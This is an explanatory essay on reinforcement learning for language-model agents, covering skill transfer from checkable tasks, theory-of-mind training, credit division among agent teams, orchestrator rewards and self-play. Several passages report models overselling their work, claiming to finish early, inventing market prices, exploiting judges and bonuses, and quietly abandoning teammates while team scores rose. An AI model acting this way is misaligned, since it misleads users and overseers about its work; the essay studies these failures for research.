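Maths training still carried over a good deal. Its share of the chat-trained gain is (29.9 − 4.3)/(61.2 − 4.3), or 45 per cent, on AlpacaEval and 71 per cent on Arena-Hard. But the starting point was a raw model that could barely hold a conversation. A quarter of its Arena-Hard replies ran on until they hit the length limit, against 3 per cent after maths training, so part of the gain is probably just learning to answer and stop. When Yin and colleagues started from a Llama model that already followed instructions, the shares were 17 and 6 per cent. (That model's maths improved little too, so there was less to carry over.)

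The conversation scores also come from a model judge, and the reward model may favor the same kinds of replies as that judge. Yin and colleagues partly checked for this with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave the same ranking but shrank the AlpacaEval gap from 31 points to 13. They also discounted length and formatting on Arena-Hard, and chat training still led by 77.0 to 62.8. No person rated the replies, though, so the study measures only whether skills carry over to producing replies that model judges score highly. It also tests only single replies to single requests, so it doesn't cover anything like a negotiation, where the other party responds and has different goals.

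### From maths to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of subjects, though again none of the tasks involved a second party. It examined more than 20 open models with strong maths scores and found that most had not improved to a similar degree in other areas. The training method best predicted whether they had. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained to copy worked solutions often lost some.

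In a controlled experiment with a similar result, Huan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 47,000 maths examples, once using GRPO with an answer check and once by having it copy a stronger model's solutions. The GRPO version improved from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent on a coding test and stayed about the same at following instructions (69.2 to 70.0). The copying version fell from 69.2 to 42.3 at following instructions, and from 35.7 to 2.3 on a test of spotting made-up facts.

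They summarise transfer as a Transferability Index:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on maths tests}}$$

The GRPO model's index was 79.6 on other reasoning tests and 29.3 on tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. A single test inflates each figure. Most of the 79.6 comes from a planning test on which the model rose from 10.7 to 65.4, and without that test the index is about 15. The 29.3 falls to about 5 without the passage questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Relative gains become very large when the starting score is low, and a raw model often starts low because it doesn't answer in the expected form. Unlike the carry-over share, the index compares gains elsewhere with gains in maths, so a developer can't use it to work out how much direct training would have added.

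### Reasoning about what others believe

One checkable test of social skills is the false-belief task. For example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the task is to say where Sally will look for it. A first-order question is about what Sally believes, a second-order question is about what Anne thinks Sally believes, and so on. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three datasets of such tasks, separately and in every combination, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format.

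The model did well on whatever it trained on. On FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about false beliefs rose from 27.0 to 91.5 per cent. Sarangi and Salam then used the same kind of conversation but asked the model to list the people who knew a given fact. It got 40.9 per cent right, compared with 43.0 before training. On OpenToM, a dataset not used in training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8, and the untrained one scored 59.2.

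Even when a trained model does well on new questions, it may not have learned the intended skill. On HiToM, a set of template-based stories, the untrained model did best on first-order questions and much worse on third- and fourth-order ones. After training on orders one to three, it scored 73.3 per cent on first-order questions and 94.2 per cent on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen. Someone who had learned to follow nested beliefs would find the fourth order hardest, so the model had probably found a pattern in the templates. Training on fourth-order questions alone cut first-order accuracy from 65.8 to 35.0 per cent. *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), the version that appeared with the computational linguistics conference ACL, adds that gains on unfamiliar tests came and went unpredictably during training and did not carry over from one such test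 to another.

Other studies have found more transfer. *TOM-RL* (2025) reports strong generalization to rewritten stories, higher-order questions and related datasets, though the higher-order result is weak evidence if templates give the answer away. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that a model can score up to 99 per cent on some theory-of-mind datasets through spurious patterns alone, and that questions about beliefs are especially prone to this. In that study, reinforcement learning beat supervised tuning by 6.0 per cent on stories and 2.08 per cent on conversations, with larger gains on questions about attitudes and intentions. These figures don't show how much either method improves on an untrained model.

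The breadth of the training data may explain some of the disagreement. In *ToM-Synth*, Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built training data from 6,912 structured social units and saw gains in maths, science and logic as well. A model can learn a shortcut much more easily from three datasets with 900 training examples each. The six negotiation games used to train the delegates described earlier also fit this pattern, since the training improved haggling and little else.

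### Honesty and persistence

There is less evidence on dispositions. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. It reports that most of these failures occur on tasks that are large, lie outside routine software engineering, or are hard for a program to check. This observation comes from using the models, and tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, so it can't show that the difficulty of checking causes the failures.

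Honesty may not carry over, however, because training on checkable tasks hardly affects it. The program looks at the result, so neither a false claim of success nor an admission of failure gains anything. If the check is weak, a claim that makes the work look finished may earn the reward, and the model learns to make such claims. The Craigslist buyer kept inventing market prices after training because its reward counted only the purchase price. Persistence should carry over better, since giving up on a checkable task scores zero, but stopping early is among the failures that Redwood Research lists.

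### New abilities or old ones made more likely

What carries over also depends on what reinforcement learning changes in a model, and researchers disagree about that. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance for one problem is

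$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 2 to 60 per cent and lowers it on another from 1 per cent to 0. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 1.5 to 30 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the untrained model will very probably solve both and the trained model only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of model. Trained models did better at small $k$, but untrained ones overtook them on every maths benchmark as $k$ grew. On one benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain the pattern, because the researchers read the working for the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 from the untrained model and 23 of 25 from the trained one.

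*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reply. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average over five starting models, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Cai and colleagues then showed each model a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, trained it with reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the untrained models. But the new ideas may have come from the stronger model, since Yue and colleagues had already found that copying a stronger model can add abilities.

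In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew everything it had seen. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. Many test problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the length limit. Before the reward training, the model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 such problems in 1,024 attempts each, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterwards, it solved these reliably within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that merged several steps into one and had never appeared in its data.

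Training the model to copy its own successful attempts worked less well than GRPO, because successful attempts can contain invalid steps and the model copies those too. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failed attempts. The main result held for an ordinary 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits, and the shortcuts it learned worked with new variables.

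The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities by making single steps more reliable. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 40 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts, and even 1,024 attempts have only a one in ten chance of including a success. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, a single attempt succeeds 35 per cent of the time, so the model can in practice solve a task that was previously out of reach, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

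The reweighting account explains most of the gain for small models on ordinary maths. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an untrained model write solutions and substituted the trained model's next word or word fragment only where the two models' first choices differed, about 4 per cent of the time. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35 per cent. Yin and colleagues' result also supports this account, since chat requests that rarely mention maths are unlikely to have taught the model new maths.

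For coordination, reweighting abilities the model already has may be enough. Ruth's assistant gets one conversation with Tomas, and no program can pick the best of 256 attempts, so an ability that shows up once in 50 attempts is nearly useless to her until training makes it show up regularly. A model that has read a great deal of human correspondence may well have many such abilities. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that something similar happens with social questions. It attributes the advantage of RLVR-trained models on theory-of-mind tests to greater robustness rather than new ways of reasoning. This hypothesis comes from comparing finished models, but if it is right, general training can make a social skill more reliable even though narrow training on false-belief questions failed to build it.

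### The argument for a barrier

Some researchers expect a lasting gap between tasks that are easy to check and those that are hard to check.

1. Reinforcement learning improves a model mainly on the differences its reward can detect.
2. Hard-to-check tasks have no reward that separates good results from bad ones well enough.
3. Gains on checkable tasks carry over only weakly.

If all three hold, more training on checkable tasks widens the gap. Wei states a strong form of the starting premise, called "verifier's law", in which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

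That premise is the safest, but it supports a gradual difference between checkable and uncheckable tasks better than a sharp divide. *The Verification Horizon*, a study of rewards for coding agents, treats even tests of code as proxies, which makes checkability a matter of degree.

Some hard-to-check tasks still have a usable reward. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual split between easy and hard to verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the hard tasks differ so much from each other. One commenter on it expects AI to master tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the other hard ones. For example, checking whether an agreement lasts six months is expensive but possible, while no amount of money settles whether it was fair. Imperfect rewards can also teach a model something, as chat training with a reward model shows, although policies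 learn to exploit them.

The argument depends on carry-over being weak, and the evidence for that is mixed. Shares of 45 and 71 per cent show that some skill carries over. Shares of 6 and 17 per cent, and a belief skill that vanished when the answer had to be a list, suggest that little carries over once a model can already hold a conversation. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2026) found that training on only easy or only hard examples did not bring consistent gains across the whole range of difficulty. This is only an analogy for checkability, which is a different property from difficulty.

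Even if the premises hold, models can improve steadily at both checkable and uncheckable tasks while the gap between them widens. People tend to judge hard-to-check work by whether it is good enough to use, so a model can improve for years without anyone noticing if its work is not yet usable.

### Measuring it for coordination

None of these studies measures carry-over to a real coordination task, because $S_B$ requires a score for a result that nobody can score. A developer could instead use a result that is slow but observable, such as whether two people are keeping an agreement three months later. Following Yin and colleagues' design, the developer could train three copies of the same starting model with the same number of prompts and the same optimizer. One copy would train on maths, one on invented negotiations scored by formula, and one on follow-up reports from earlier agreements.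 The three copies and the starting model would then mediate between new people, and three months later the developer would ask those people what had happened, without using a model judge.

The test would have to be large. Suppose agreements hold 60 per cent of the time with the untrained model and 70 per cent with the copy trained on follow-ups. A carry-over share of 10 per cent would then give a rate of 61 per cent, and a share of 50 per cent would give 65 per cent. Telling those two rates apart at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power takes about 2,300 agreements for each of the four versions of the model, or 9,200 in all.

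The developer could use the same conversations to test separately for the three things that might carry over. To test honesty, it could give each mediator private facts about the dispute and later search the transcripts for claims that contradict them. To test the social skill, it could ask the copies what each party knew, using a form of question that none of them had trained on. Comparing the maths copy with the negotiation copy would show whether general reasoning accounts for most of what carries over. A share near zero for both copies would be strong evidence of a barrier, at least for mediation.

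## Dividing credit among agents that work as a team

A mediator that works alone gets the whole score for its result. When several agents produce one result together, a program may be able to check the result but not show which agents were responsible for it. The simplest response is to give every agent the team's score, but this can reinforce the wrong behavior even when the score is correct.

Suppose agents A and B fill in a table of company data by searching the web, and their score is the share of cells they get right. A alone scores 0.6 and B alone scores 0.2. Together they score 1.0, because the last fifth of the cells need a fact from each of them. In one attempt only A works, and the team scores 0.6. In another only B works, and the team scores 0.2. The mean is 0.4, so GRPO makes B's idleness in the first attempt more likely and B's work in the second less likely. GRPO can reinforce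 harmful work in the same way. If B had spent the first attempt overwriting some of A's correct cells, the team might have scored 0.5, which would still be above the mean, and GRPO would have made the overwriting more likely.

Averaged over many attempts, the shared score does show whether an agent's work helps. If each agent works in half of the attempts, independently of the other, the team averages 0.6 when B works and 0.3 when B doesn't. But if a developer compares one attempt in which B works with one in which B idles, B's work looks worse a quarter of the time, because A worked only in the second. This comparison is less reliable for larger teams. In a team of ten whose members each add a tenth of the score, the attempt in which a given agent worked scores higher 59 per cent of the time. In a team of a hundred, the figure is 53 per cent.

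Extra attempts don't help if an agent's idleness never changes the score. If the table passed whenever at least half its cells were right, A's work alone would always be enough, and B's work would never make a difference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers train teams of language models, lists such free-riding among the recurring failures of shared rewards.

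### Three ways to divide one score

Let $v(S)$ be the score that a set $S$ of agents gets without the others, and $N$ the whole team. The shared reward is $v(N)$ for everybody. The difference reward subtracts what the team would have scored without the agent:

$$D_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For A this is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and for B it is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The Shapley value, which the agents in the team-formation games came close to when they split their prize, averages what an agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble:

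$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i) \big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents and $P_i$ is the set of agents that arrived before agent $i$. If A arrives first, it adds 0.6 and B then adds 0.4. If B arrives first, it adds 0.2 and A then adds 0.8. A's average over the two orders is 0.7 and B's is 0.3.

| Reward | A gets | B gets | Sum | Extra rollouts per attempt, $n$ agents | Extra rollouts, 10 agents |
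|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | $n$ | 10 |
| Shapley | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | $2^n - 2$ | 1,022 |

Computing the difference reward takes one rerun of the task per agent, with that agent removed, and computing the exact Shapley value takes one rerun for every smaller team. Developers can estimate the Shapley value from a few random orders in which the agents join the team, which takes $n-1$ extra runs per order for $n$ agents, but the estimate is noisy. Language models also give different answers on different runs, so a single rerun may not show what the smaller team would usually score.

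Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to exactly the team's score, but they can reward duplicated work. Suppose B learns to fill in cells that A would have filled in anyway, so that B alone now scores 0.6 while the pair still scores 1.0. B's Shapley value rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but its difference reward stays at 0.4, because that reward is the team's score minus the score without B, which B can't change. An agent can therefore raise its difference reward only by raising the team's score.

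The difference reward works poorly when agents can replace each other. If either of two agents could complete the whole table alone, both would get zero, and neither would have a reason to keep working. The Shapley value would give each of them 0.5.

The choice of credit method matters only because the agents' work interacts. If the pair scored 0.8 together, which is the sum of their separate scores, the difference reward and the Shapley value would both give A 0.6 and B 0.2, and a developer could just score each agent's own cells. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) shows mathematically that splitting a task among separately trained agents saves training data when the subtasks are independent, because the hardest subtask then sets the amount of data needed. When the subtasks depend on each other, as they do in most coordination tasks, their difficulties add up and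 the advantage shrinks.

### Critics and counterfactual messages

A centralized critic avoids reruns by estimating them. During training, a separate network sees what every agent observed and did, and learns to predict the team's score, $Q(s, a)$, from the state $s$ and the agents' joint action $a$. The agents themselves still act on what each can see. A standard method from research on smaller networks, COMA, then compares an agent's action with what that agent would usually have done, while holding the other agents' actions fixed:

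$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_{-i}, a'_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action $a'_i$ agent $i$ might take after observing $o_i$, and $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions. Suppose A is working and B works half the time. An accurate critic predicts 1.0 if B works and 0.6 if B idles, which averages 0.8, so B gets +0.2 for working and −0.2 for idling. If A is idle, the critic predicts 0.2 if B works and 0 if B idles, so B gets +0.1 for working. B's work now gets a positive signal whether or not A works, and computing that signal takes no extra rollouts.

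The weakness is that the critic has to learn these predictions from team scores. If B has worked in every attempt, the critic has no data on what happens when B idles, so its 0.6 is a guess. Summing over alternative actions also works better in a game with a few possible moves than in a conversation, where an agent could send any message.

Counterfactual credit for messages uses a sample of alternative messages instead of a sum over all of them. The developer freezes the conversation just before a message, has the same agent write a few substitutes, and lets the conversation continue from each. The original message's credit is the score it led to minus the average score of the substitutes. C3 is the only method in the survey's collection that does this. Zhang argues that messages need this method because a shared score gives routine chatter as much credit as a warning that a plan will fail,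 which can save a long project.

The number of extra messages needed to finish the alternative conversations grows quickly with length. With four substitutes for each message, the agents have to write up to 180 extra messages for a ten-message conversation and up to 760 for a twenty-message one. A project of 1,500 steps would need about 4.5 million. Zhang suggests learning a model to predict what would have happened instead, but found no published example. Neither approach is available when the other party is a real person, because a person like Tomas can't be returned to an earlier point in a conversation.

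### What an orchestrator decides

Many teams of language models have a leader, usually called an orchestrator, that splits up a task and hands the parts to helpers. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this job to two actions. The orchestrator can delegate, by writing a helper's instructions and choosing its background information, tools and underlying model, or it can finish, by giving the final answer. It chooses again after each helper reports back. Training it to copy expert examples of these decisions raised its first-attempt success on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and tools, by 11.51 per cent.

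Zhang splits the job more finely, into five decisions, and looks for reinforcement learning methods that train each one. The survey covers work up to 4 May 2026.

| Decision | How researchers have trained it |
|---|---|
| When to create a helper | Bonuses for working in parallel, or search over possible plans |
| Whom to give a subtask | A central critic that scores the orchestrator's choices |
| What to say to helpers | Counterfactual credit for messages, rewards for settling debates, learned choices of who talks to whom |
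| How to combine their results | A separate reward for the agent that merges the reports |
| When to stop | No method found |

So four of the five decisions had a training method, and the exception was when to stop. This count comes from one researcher's selection of 84 works, about 50 of them directly about teams of language models, and a method for stopping may have existed outside it. The systems in the selection stopped when they reached a fixed number of steps or when a checker confirmed the answer. An orchestrator can't learn from either rule when another round isn't worth the resources it uses. Suppose one more round of checking would raise the chance of a correct table from 80 to 83 per cent but use resources valued at 5 points of success. The orchestrator should stop, and it could learn this from a reward that subtracts the value of the resources used from success.

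A later paper, *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this problem. It trains an orchestrator that sets one intermediate goal at a time, plans the subtasks for it, and then either sets another goal or answers. During training, the orchestrator makes an earlier decision again from the same history, and the system runs each version to the end. One of the three rewards compares how much work followed each version of the decision and favors those that finished sooner. Another favors plans that helpers can carry out. The training signal applies only to goals and plans, so the decision to stop improves only as a side effect.

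The remaining reward, for success, is the probability that a decision is better than one that never succeeds, calculated from how many of its continuations ended in a correct answer. This gives less credit when there are few continuations. One success in one continuation gives 0.83, two in four give 0.92 and four in four give 0.996. The formula therefore separates hopeless decisions from promising ones far better than decent decisions from excellent ones. The trained orchestrator still beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks.

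### How Kimi K2.5 learned to use helpers

The most detailed public account of a large trained orchestrator is *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It describes training in which only the orchestrator learns. The helpers are frozen earlier copies of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports as part of its environment. This avoids having to divide credit among the helpers, which is difficult because some may do poor work even when the final answer is right, or good work when it is wrong. However, training can't improve the helpers while they are frozen.

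The reward for an attempt has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The performance term $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, and it is what the developers really want.

The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating helpers. It is meant to prevent what the Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that delegates badly at first scores lower than one that works alone, so if it were trained only on the performance term, it might stop delegating before learning to do it well.

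The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. Without it, an orchestrator could earn the first bonus by creating dozens of helpers with nothing useful to do, which the Kimi Team call spurious parallelism. Completion is only a proxy for useful work, because a helper can finish a pointless subtask, and many tiny subtasks are easy to finish.

The Kimi Team reduce the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that the orchestrator gains nothing from either bonus by the end. Zhang points out that they have not published the schedule. The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the bonuses fade too early, and it has time to learn to exploit them if they fade too late.

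The Kimi Team also limit the time an attempt may take, measured in critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i} \Big)$$

The step count for each stage $t$ is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest helper. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three helpers that need 20, 15 and 5 steps, the count is 21, although the helpers take 40 steps in total. Dividing the 5-step job among five more helpers doesn't lower the count, while halving the 20-step job lowers it to 16. The limit therefore favours dividing the work evenly, which a bonus for the number of helpers can't do.

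On broad web searches, the team of agents scored 79.0 on item-level F1, which measures how completely and accurately the answer is filled in, against 72.8 for a single agent. The team was also up to 4.5 times faster. In announcing the model, Kimi also reported an 80 per cent cut in running time in internal tests. The trained team beat a single agent in these comparisons, but this may be partly because a team can do more searching in total. No published experiment removes the reward's terms one by one to test which of them mattered.

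An outside test suggests that Kimi K2.5 learned to run helpers in parallel better than it learned to benefit from them. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, now an older generation, as orchestrators with the same pool of helpers. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. A model judge also scored how well the orchestrators split tasks, delegated them and combined the results, and the scores for combining were lowest. Kimi's reward includes bonuses for creating helpers and for helpers finishing their tasks, but the orchestrator learns to merge their reports only from the final score.

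### Training the helpers too

More recent work gives the helpers credit of their own. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), an orchestrator and up to 16 helpers, all run by the same model, answer research questions together and learn at the same time. The system makes four complete attempts at each question and gives each one an advantage based on its final answer, as GRPO does. The orchestrator receives this advantage unchanged. A model judge sorts each helper's report into one of three classes, which determines that helper's credit.

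The judge has to assess whether the report could have been useful, regardless of how the orchestrator used it or whether the final answer was right. A helper can count as helpful if it rules out a tempting wrong answer with good evidence. Stating the right answer without evidence counts as neutral, which removes the reward for a lucky guess. The old problem remains for neutral reports, because they still get the team's ordinary advantage. The method needs no reruns, but it again relies on a model judge, with the risk that a policy will learn to write reports that the judge rates highly but that aren't useful.

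*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) uses neither a leader nor a judge. Agents act one after another, and credit passes backward from the last agent. The agent acting at turn $t$ bids $b_t$, keeps a fraction $1 - b_t$ of the value that reaches it, and passes the rest to the agent before it. If A acts first, B acts second, the final reward is 1 and both bids are 0.5, B keeps 0.5, A keeps 0.25, and the system discards the remaining 0.25. In the table example, A contributes far more than B but would get less under these bids. Credit depends on position and bids, so it matches contribution only if the agents learn bids that produce that match.

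*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) keeps the central critic but has it give feedback in words. Each agent's policy is a set of written instructions for a language model whose weights never change. After an episode, the critic reads the full record and writes, for each agent, how its actions helped or hurt the outcome. Another model turns these comments into suggested changes, a third combines the suggestions from several episodes, and a fourth rewrites the instructions.

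The clearest test is Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball and each piston sees only its own part of the screen. TextGrad, an earlier method, also revises instructions from written feedback but doesn't divide credit among agents.

| Pistons | LangMARL | TextGrad | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.2 | 33.5 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 29.6 | 24.3 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 17.2 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 22.9 | 14.3 | 8.6 |

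LangMARL's lead grows with the size of the team, as expected if the benefit comes from identifying what each agent contributed. It led the best alternative by only 2.2 points on MATH and 3.1 on HumanEval, which one agent can attempt alone. However, the scores on these tests and on Pistonball use different scales. The critic's explanations are also guesses, like Sotopia-RL's ratings of single messages.

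OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company also sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other and encouragement to reach objectives together (Understanding AI, *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, October 2026). He called this behaviour very difficult to train. Joint training also lets a team settle into habits that only its own members follow.

### Good results from a poor division of labour

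A program can check the overall result in almost all of these team tasks. It can compare a finished table with known answers, mark a research answer right or wrong, run tests on software or measure how far a ball has moved. These checks don't show who should have done what, or whether the team needed all its members. The problem in Ruth and Tomas's meeting is different, because there the quality of the result itself is in dispute.

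A perfect test result can hide coordination problems, as a software project at the company Cursor shows. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how planner agents divided up the work of rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, and worker agents wrote the code. Every configuration of the new system passed 100 per cent of a hidden test suite with millions of queries. But while Cursor was building the system, some planners had unknowingly designed the same feature twice in different ways, and others had blocked each other with competing edits. In Cursor's own account, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) concludes that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

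A developer could therefore use total cost as a rough signal of how well the team divided its work. But cost is another score shared by the whole team, so it shows that effort was wasted without showing which planner should have left the feature alone. An agent can also lower it just as well by skipping useful checks as by avoiding duplicate work.

### Effort that pays the team but not the agent

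Agents may also be penalized for the work they do. Suppose B loses 0.35 when it works, because its searches use tokens that count against its own reward. Its work raises the team's score from 0.6 to 1.0, so it is worth doing. But if each agent receives half of the team's score, B gains only 0.2 from working and does better by idling. The Shapley value gives it 0.3, which is still too little. The full shared score and the difference reward both give it the whole 0.4.

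Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams. Holmström showed in 1982 that when nobody can observe individual effort, no rule that divides exactly the team's output among its members can give them all the right incentive. A firm can't pay out 1.2 from an output of 1.0 without outside money. Training rewards are only numbers, so a developer can give out the difference reward's total of 1.2 even when the team produces only 1.0. The problem returns when a developer gives agents fixed shares or separate local scores, or when deployed agents work for separate owners who each cover their own costs.

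Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game to test how language models behave in this position. Two agents each have a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that checks gives up a local reward of 0.35 and incurs a fee $k$, usually 0.10. It can then post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds if both agents pick their best safe option.

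In one version, scripted partners ensured that finding out always led to success, worth 1.0 to the team as a whole. An agent with a share $\alpha$ of that value gains from finding out only if

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

With a fee of 0.10, finding out costs 0.45 and is well worth it for the team, but an agent with a 40 per cent share loses by doing so. Malenfant varied the share and tested nine fees. On average, the share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to find out differed from the formula's by 0.013. The average difference was 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8.

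The models did not always follow their incentives. Claude Fable 5 chose to find out in 97.9 per cent of the cases where doing so lowered its own reward, and Opus did so in 46.3 per cent. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and their written reasons sometimes put the other agent's safety ahead of their own reward. Training agents on private shares of the reward could weaken this willingness, since every such choice would score lower than the selfish one.

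Malenfant also tried improving the models with GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. The score here covered the full game, combining local work, correct choices, team success and fees. For the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of decisions in which it paid to find out fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the training cases the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke the link between visible value and danger, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one. A developer looking only at the team's score would have missed that the agents had almost stopped helping each other.

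Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, applies counterfactual credit to finding out which option is unsafe. It builds pairs of cases with identical text but different unsafe options, so an agent can't get both right from the text alone. It then plays each case with and without the step of finding out, and credits that step with the difference it makes to the result, minus its cost. Across five models, with three runs each, the agents kept finding out and warning each other under all three patterns of danger. Muse Spark and Opus did so almost perfectly. The smaller open models asked for the information but often failed to use it, which the team's score alone would not have distinguished from failing to ask.

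## What self-play supplies and what it does not

An agent learning to deal with others needs someone to practise with. Self-play provides this easily by having copies of one policy fill every role. Ruth's assistant can rehearse a negotiation thousands of times against a copy of itself in the role of Tomas's assistant. Because the copy is always as strong as the learner, the practice gets harder at a suitable pace as the learner improves. In an even win-or-lose game, equally strong players each win about half the time, so GRPO gets a signal from nearly every group of attempts.

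Self-play doesn't supply the score. If the two copies settle on 11:00, nothing in their exchange shows whether that was a good time for Ruth. Rules or a judge have to decide that, even when a system also invents its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes coding problems for itself to solve. An interpreter runs each proposed program, rejects any that are invalid, unsafe or inconsistent in their output, and so establishes the right answer, which it couldn't do for a meeting.

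What a model learns from playing itself also depends on whether the players' interests conflict, coincide or do some of each.

### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. Let $u(\tau, \sigma)$ be the average score of strategy $\tau$ against strategy $\sigma$. If the game treats both players alike, a strategy that meets its own copy averages zero, because the two scores are equal and add up to zero. Self-play comes to rest at a strategy $\sigma$ when no other strategy would score better against the current copy:

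$$u(\tau, \sigma) \le u(\sigma, \sigma) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

This also means that no opponent can beat $\sigma$ on average. A stranger who plays differently from the copy can only lower their own score, which raises the policy's. In games with unequal roles, the model can play each role half the time, which makes the contest even overall.

Self-play training doesn't always reach an unexploitable strategy. In rock–paper–scissors, a policy that always plays rock learns to beat its copy with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again, and so on forever. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if each player keeps choosing the best reply to the average of everything its opponent has played so far, those averages approach an unexploitable strategy in any finite two-player zero-sum game. Developers approximate this by having the policy play against stored earlier versions of itself.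 Training also tries only small changes to a language model's current behaviour, so the model can stop improving when no small change helps, even though a very different strategy would win.

The guarantee also applies only to a finished strategy, and a policy that is still learning can be badly exploitable. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of 2-billion-parameter models on matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two ordinary learners averaged −0.03 and 0.03 per round, close to the zero that theory predicts. When they instead trained one player to exploit how the other learns, that player averaged 0.99, winning nearly every round.

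In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game called Kuhn poker, and a simple trading game. The model received a score only at the end of each game, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The researchers subtracted the running average for the same game and role from each score to get the advantage. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a win has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning after about 200 updates and left its thinking sections empty.

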